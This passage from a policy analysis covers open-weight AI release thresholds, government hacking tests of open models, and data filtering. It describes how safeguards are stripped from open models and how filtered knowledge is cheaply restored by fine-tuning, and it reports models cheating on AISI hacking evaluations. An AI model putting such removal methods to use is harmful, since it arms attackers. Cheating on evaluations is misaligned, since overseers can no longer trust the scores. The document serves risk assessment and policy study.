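Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how soon each group could get a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Together with the other criteria, they suggest what a review of a particular model would have to establish:

- **What exactly is the capability, and over what period does the decision apply?** A substitute for finding software flaws may be no substitute for exploiting them.
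- **Who might misuse it?** Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes specifying adversaries' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins, so that evaluators don't choose a convenient adversary afterwards.
- **What could each group use instead, and how soon?** The answer should cover theft, copying, foreign models and independent development, and say whether anyone could withdraw the substitute.
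- **How many people could cause harm only because of the release?** The review should also estimate how long the safeguards would deter them once someone publishes a version without any.
- **What do defenders need?** Some need the weights, while others need only hosted access or a finished repair. The time that counts is the time until protection is installed.
- **How bad is the worst plausible misuse, and how far apart are the experts' estimates?** If they differ by a factor of a thousand, an average of them is of little use.
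- **What would people lose if the developer waited?** This includes research, privacy and independence as well as money.
- **How has the total risk changed since a fixed date, and what would happen if every developer made the same choice?**
- **What would reopen the decision?** Commey suggests new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

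## Thresholds: training compute, capability and distance from the best open model

Answering those questions for a single model could take experts weeks, and Özcan and colleagues found more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Nobody can review them all, so governments and companies use thresholds to pick out the few that need attention.

| | Training compute | Capability | Distance from the best open model |
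|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Operations used in training | What the model can do in tests | The model's lead over weights that anyone can download |
| Who measures it | The developer, from its own records | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | A regulator or developer comparing models |
| When | Before and during training | After training, before release | At release, and again when a better open model appears |
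| Main failure | Efficient models stay below the line | Tests miss what users later get out of the model | One careless release raises the limit for everyone |

### Training compute

A compute threshold counts the calculations that go into training, which Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares to movements of the beads on an abacus. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

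**operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text**

Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some technical documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

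American rules have mostly set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the National Law Review reports. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, although the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the law sets no standard the plan has to meet. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating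 the Frontier* (2026), and both take effect in 2027.

Neither line forbids anyone to publish weights. Crossing one brings duties such as testing and reporting.

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute falls between the two thresholds, at almost four times the European one and 38 per cent of the Californian one. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while Californian law doesn't class it as a frontier model. Because Meta released it in July 2024, the company has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the EU AI Act.

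Five months after Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total and well below both lines. The European line therefore covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on most measures in DeepSeek's own tests.

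The American threshold has the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, an Anthropic employee later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

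If so, Anthropic remains covered in California, because the law applies to any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. But its duties for individual frontier models wouldn't apply to the smaller Claude models, however capable they are. The law wouldn't apply at all to a company that kept every model below 10²⁶.

A fixed compute threshold will probably correspond to a higher level of capability each year. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as it once did for image recognition, a capability that took 10²⁶ training operations in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in late 2026.

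Compute thresholds still have an advantage that is hard to replace, which is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so a regulator can arrange tests in advance. Some states have considered spending thresholds instead. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. But efficiency gains also lower costs, so a spending threshold goes out of date in much the same way.

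In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a stronger model. Laboratories would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they break into computers.

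### Capability

Capability thresholds measure the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, then tests each new model for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The testers then compare the two groups' success rates.

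Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The table gives one threshold from each of four companies' 2025 policies.

| Company | Example of a threshold | What happens if a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards must be in place before deployment |
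| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons of mass destruction | Stronger limits on use and stronger protection of the weights |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for actors with low or medium resources to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards on deployment and a recommended level of security |
| Meta | Significant help towards carrying out a catastrophic attack | No release until Meta has reduced the risk |

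The companies have since changed some of what they promise to do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

None of the four policies sets a separate capability threshold for publishing weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do call for better protection against theft above certain thresholds, and a company can't protect weights that anyone can download. In practice this rules out publishing the most dangerous models, but the companies remain free to choose below those thresholds. Meta considers its deployment plans when it judges a model's risk, so it can treat published weights more strictly, but its policy gives little guidance on how much more. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, which doesn't commit the company to publishing one.

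The same level of capability should lead to different decisions for hosted and published models. A hosted model that could help a novice make a weapon may be acceptable if its safeguards work. If the weights will be published, testers need to measure what the model can do after someone has removed the safeguards and fine-tuned it for the task. They also need to leave a margin, because people will spend years finding better ways to use the weights. OpenAI promised to test its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 against its Preparedness Framework, and in July 2025 it delayed the release, citing safety.

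OpenAI and Meta also measure added risk differently. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so newer models don't change the baseline. Meta's highest level applies to models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, a condition that becomes harder to meet each time someone else releases a comparable model. Two companies using these different standards could therefore get the same result on the same test and reach opposite decisions.

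Something like this may have happened in 2025. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on a general index of capability. Such an index mostly measures skills like mathematics and coding and is little guide to whether a model can help with weapons, so Özcan and colleagues go too far when they present R1 as functionally similar and even more capable. But nobody had to test R1 for its ability to help with weapons before publishing it.

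Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave a lot of discretion to developers, who usually test their own products. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argues that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect. Outsiders can't always check a government's thresholds either. The US government's threshold for cyber capabilities is classified.

### Distance from the best open model

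In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time put export controls on model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence to send their weights to much of the world. It exempted three groups:

- models whose weights someone had already published
- closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one
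- models built from published weights, if the extra training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher

The second exemption is a relative threshold. The bureau reasoned that nobody who threatened American security would bother to obtain a closed model if they could download a better one. It exempted published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks".

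The reasoning is sound but incomplete. It kept the rule from restricting what adversaries already had. It also meant that a company might need a licence to send weights to one customer in India but not to post them publicly. The Dutch export licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper had the same flaw.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have been outside the rule even if it had stayed in force with the same threshold.

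No open model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the rule appeared, so the relative threshold made little difference at first. As open models improved, it would have exempted more and more closed models. Each exemption makes sense on its own, but the threshold writes the small-steps problem into law and lets the least careful developer in the world set the limit for everyone.

A relative threshold also needs a way to rank models. Llama 3.1 405B used over ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but did worse on most tests, so their ranking depends on the measure. A model can also be mediocre overall but unusually good at virology. The threshold should therefore be based on how well models perform the particular dangerous task, including how much each improves with fine-tuning.

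A threshold set relative to the best open model rises whenever a more capable open model is released. Regulators could slow this rise by updating the comparison once a year instead of after every release, and by refusing to raise the threshold above a fixed capability limit. The fixed limit would then be the main protection against the worst dangers, and the relative threshold would mainly prevent pointless restrictions on everything else.

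### The tiered proposal

Thresholds can allow degrees of openness between full release and none. In a July 2025 proposal that reappeared in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues propose making each model as open as its developer can show is safe. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model crossed a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it, or outsiders could experiment with it in a closed environment. Models too dangerous even for this limited access would not be released.

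This makes mistakes less harmful. If a regulator wrongly flags a harmless model, researchers have to apply for access, but they don't lose the model entirely. The proposal would also require the developer to produce evidence that the risks are under control, whereas Meta's framework holds a model back once the company finds that it adds significantly to the danger. The evidence is often unclear, and that is when the two approaches differ most.

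The proposal sets no numerical thresholds. It leaves them to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long. That is understandable, but a developer can't use the proposal to tell which tier a model belongs in. The specialists may also disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two recent reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation. Both found that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise, but RAND, which looked at general-purpose language models, was much more worried than the academies, which looked mainly at specialised design tools. An institute that relied only on the RAND report might choose a very different threshold from one that relied only on the academies' report.

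### False alarms and missed cases

A threshold produces a false alarm when it flags a harmless model and a missed case when it lets a dangerous one through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year and 20 are dangerous. A compute line decides which models someone must test, and the tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models they examine but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. With a high compute line, testers see 95 models, 15 of them dangerous. With a lower line they see 420, including all 20. (All these numbers are invented.)

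| Compute line | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Low | 420 | 16 | 4 | 40 |

With the high compute threshold, five of the eight missed models are never tested, so better tests alone wouldn't find them. This is the main argument for a low threshold when it only decides who has to run tests. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that even 10²⁵ FLOP may be too high for this purpose. But a low threshold also covers small developers who can't afford elaborate testing, so the first test would have to be cheap.

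Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on the costs:

**restrict if the chance that the model is dangerous > B ÷ (B + H)**

B is the benefit people lose if a harmless model is restricted, and H is the net harm that restricting a dangerous one prevents. If B is $50 million, the earlier illustration of what blocking one release might cost, and H is $5 billion, restriction is worthwhile when the model has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. At these values, the low line in the table adds 32 false alarms, which cost $1.6 billion, and prevents $20 billion of harm.

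But H counts only the harm that restriction prevents. If attackers can download something nearly as good, restriction might prevent only 2 per cent as much harm, or $100 million per model. The four extra models caught would then save $400 million, and the low line would do more harm than good. The distance from the best open model therefore belongs in the decision, even though it makes a poor limit on its own. Regulators can use compute to choose which models to test, capability to identify the dangerous ones, and this distance to judge whether restriction would achieve much.

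### Raising and retiring thresholds

To keep covering the same capability, a compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If society becomes better at coping with that capability, a threshold based on capability can rise.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency change the threshold by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In the EU, the Commission has the power to change the threshold. An agency can act faster than a legislature, which matters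 when a threshold can go out of date within a year.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also directs the department reviewing the definition to keep it aimed at models "at the frontier". This goal is awkward because, if the frontier advances, a model that could help someone build a weapon drops out of the definition even though it is as dangerous as before. Legislators anticipated this problem in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which finds that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a further law. In November 2026 the state's experts recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the exact compute figure matter less.

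Raising a capability threshold should depend on evidence about a particular defence. For software flaws, testers could run the restricted model on the current versions of widely used programs every few months. Once it found few exploitable flaws, the case for restricting it would be much weaker. For models that redesign toxins, the condition might be that every company selling made-to-order DNA screens orders with up-to-date software.

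A regulator who raises a threshold too early can't undo the mistake by lowering it again, because published weights can't be recalled. It would help to widen access to a model one tier at a time, starting with more approved researchers and ending with publication. The regulator should also wait until people have installed the defence, not just until it has been invented. Web servers still supported export-grade ciphers years after better ones were freely available.

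## What tests of open-weight models have found

A rule based on a model's capability, or on its distance from the best open model, works only if someone tests open models for dangerous skills. Governments have published such tests mainly for hacking, where testers can watch a model attack a simulated network. They have published much less on biology, where the most direct test would be an experiment too dangerous to run.

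### Months behind on hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares closed models with two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open hacking model when it was released.

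The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The eight hardest normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second part used simulated networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

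AISI then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two release dates.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
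| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore leaves out V4-Pro's result on the simulated network, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

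AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks, because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

Other comparisons suggest that how far open models lag behind closed ones depends a good deal on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general gap at four to eight months in late 2025. Moonshot released Kimi 2.5 in January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. An independent evaluation described in Lawfare found Kimi competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

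The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This helps a lot in simple attacks on many targets, but much less in long attacks where V4-Pro rarely gets far.

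AISI warns that it probably slightly underestimated the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Attackers have every reason to make that effort. AISI also reported that month that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating could inflate the scores, but it would distort the comparison less if open and closed models cheated about equally.

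### Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks. In April, two newer closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI points out that its July figures can't be used to predict whether open models will make the same jump.

Some early evidence came from Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published preliminary results on 23 July (CAISI, 2026). They used two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious result is running any code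 the attacker chooses.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Some of these figures come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

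K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models. So even though open models trail by only a few months, the gap in capability can be large if closed models improved a lot in that time.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. With only one success in ten, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. Real networks are usually harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers built in. Still, when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April, it was only the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks.

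The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have few good examples of hacking to learn from. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to open models. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking than into other skills.

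If the July lag held, open models equal to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have appeared between August and November 2026. It is unclear whether they did, because AISI had published no newer comparison by late November. Meanwhile, the best models kept improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted flaw.

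### What attackers have been using

In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that guide an AI model through an attack. Security teams had built these frameworks to test their own defences. The NCSC said that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that one framework, Artex, was reportedly behind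 a breach of the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. It also made them noisier, so defenders who monitor their systems can usually detect them, although future frameworks may be quieter.

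The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Its analyst Eric Loui said that a good framework can turn even an easily obtained open model such as DeepSeek into a powerful hacking tool. He described such models as older, with safeguards that are easy to bypass. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI system only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

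This is good evidence that open weights have helped real attackers, but it also suggests that the attackers didn't need the newest ones. Withholding a new model would not have stopped an attacker who was getting good results from an old DeepSeek model and unpatched software.

No one knows how much of the rise is due to open weights. The NCSC named open models and resold access together and gave no figures for either. Without an open model, an attacker might have bought resold access instead, or given up because it cost too much. The frameworks may also account for much of the increase. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out shortly before the attacks began to rise, but the timing alone doesn't show that they contributed.

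Each company that investigates misuse sees only part of it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. The security company Sophos could prove that one group had used AI because the attackers left their tools on a device it could examine. Attacks usually leave no such evidence, so Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any company can show. The undercount is probably worst for open models, because an attacker who runs one privately leaves no record with a company hosting the model.

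It would help if investigators recorded which model an attacker used and how they got it, whenever they can find out. Developers of closed models could do a lot by finding and closing the accounts behind resold access if most attackers rely on it, but little if most attackers use open models.

### Worst-case testing

AISI ran the open models more or less as their developers published them. An attacker would probably alter them.

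Before releasing a model, a developer can run worst-case tests on its own machines. It removes the model's refusals, trains the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task and gives it useful tools, such as web search. Then the developer compares the altered model with closed models and with the open models that people can already download.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. Neither version did as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology. It treated this small added risk as acceptable and published the weights.

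Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a biology test of unwritten laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

OpenAI's reasoning depends partly on o3 being below the threshold. Because o3 is a hosted model, similar scores also don't mean similar risk. One objection to the other comparison, with existing open models, is that a series of small increases in capability can add up to a large one.

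Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight, and that people have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards. Those versions don't count against OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI had assumed when it ran its tests that people would make them.

A worst-case test is still much better than a test of the original model, but few developers publish one. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests. Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

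A worst-case test can also go out of date, because it shows only what one team could get from a model with the methods of the time. In 2026, attackers were getting useful work from older models by adding new frameworks. OpenAI couldn't have tested gpt-oss with tools that didn't exist yet. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

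### Filtering the training data

Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data because a model can't easily explain what it never learned. They hope this gap in its knowledge will be harder to undo than training to refuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge of biological weapons out of language models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some of them on filtered text, and then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or about 25,000 scientific papers, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

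That makes filtering more than ten times as durable as the best earlier methods, but reversing it is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would take one fine-tuning run costing about $50. If the same amount of text were enough for a larger model that uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, the computing would cost roughly $270. A state or a criminal gang could easily afford that. As Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge, collecting suitable text and knowing how to run the training may be harder than paying for it.

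Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. It therefore works best against people who don't already know what to look for.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. They are usually small and open-weight, and some developers already leave viruses out of the training data. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins.

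Filtering made the models worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, as intended, with very little loss to ordinary users. The effect was stronger in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

But most of the effect came from the retrovirus family, which includes HIV. For the influenza family, filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the loss tended to be larger for virus families that the unfiltered model handled well.

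Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost skill. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced AI chip and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse on other proteins, which probably wouldn't bother an attacker. The cost rose with model size, so much larger models might cost more to restore, but the study tested none with more than 3 billion weights.

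These results suggest that filtering is worth doing but doesn't make it safe to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Filtering can stop people who lack the data, skill or patience to restore the missing knowledge, at least until somebody publishes a restored version. Some researchers are trying a variation in which training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then cut that part out of the public version and keep the full model for trusted users.

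Keeping a specialised biology model's weights and code private may not be enough either. *ReproBAIT* (2026) asked AI coding agents to rebuild three biological AI tools from limited descriptions. The agents came close to matching the original protein sequence design tool, and they matched or beat the published results on one measure for a molecule generator. They did not clearly succeed with the third tool. The researchers gave the agents the training resources, so a real attacker would have more to do, and the agents may have remembered some of the original work. Still, if an agent can rebuild a tool from its description, the training data may become easier to control than the tool itself.

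### What is known about biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking. No public study has measured how many months open models trail closed ones on dangerous biology tasks, as AISI's July study did for hacking. There is also no steady supply of real incidents to compare with the tests.

Most of the stronger results concern the leading models in general. AISI's trends report found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus when they used AI, compared with a group using only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). It also found that models were up to 90 per cent better than human experts at giving advice when a laboratory experiment went wrong. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some plans written by models were feasible, but that doesn't show that novices could have carried them out.

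*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that few public studies have tried to measure what novices can do in a real laboratory. It describes a small pilot study in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, some with an AI system and the internet and others with only the internet. Larger studies of this kind would cost more than testing a model on a set of questions, but they would give much better evidence of whether a model helps people do the work.

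The best recent evidence on open models comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and dual-use biology. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

An open model that matches a closed one at hacking may not match it in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking results, and Kimi K3 shows that a model can be strong in general but weak in one dangerous field. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 might be much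 less helpful with weapons than Opus 4.6, or about as helpful. Finding out would take a worst-case biology test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which anyone with the weights and the right expertise could still run.

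## Access arrangements between secrecy and publication

In mid-2026 the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. A developer whose model suddenly gets better at breaking into computers may therefore have less than a year before anyone can download an equivalent. Several arrangements are meant to use that time by giving some people the capability first. The oldest comes from software security, where people hold back the details of a single flaw rather than a whole model.

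### Deadlines for software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in software can publish it at once, which alerts attackers as well as users, or tell only the company that makes it, which may do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fixed time. Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, the company has 90 days to release a fix. If it meets the deadline, Google's team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. The wait matters because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

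The team rarely makes exceptions. Google Project Zero (2019) lists 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. It also reports that one company's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years, though other things may have changed in that time. According to Willis (2025), the team began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The notice names the company, the product and the deadline, but does not describe the flaw.

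*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long to wait before disclosing a software flaw publicly. A planner sets the deadline to minimise the total cost to society, and the software company then decides when to release its fix. The company pays for the fix but bears only part of the harm from attacks, so it usually moves more slowly than is best for society. The planner therefore sets a shorter deadline than the company would like. But if the deadline is too short, attackers learn about the flaw before users can protect themselves.

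### GPT-2's nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It published two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count. In a staged release like this, the developer looks for misuse of each version before publishing the next.

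OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and outside researchers had used the delay to study how convincing readers found it. But two recent Brown University graduates had already trained a model of about the same size in August, using roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

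The delay was useful for research, but by the end it protected very little. The GPT-2 release is also weak evidence that staging would catch a dangerous model, because GPT-2 proved much less harmful than OpenAI had feared. OpenAI published weights at every stage, so if it had discovered serious misuse in September, it could have withheld the last version but not recalled the others. Staging works better when the early stages use hosted access, which the developer can withdraw.

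### What hosting and vetting need

A developer that hosts a model can run classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Misuse is difficult to detect in hacking because an engineer testing a company's defences and a criminal attacking them may ask for the same thing. For this reason, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its July break-in.

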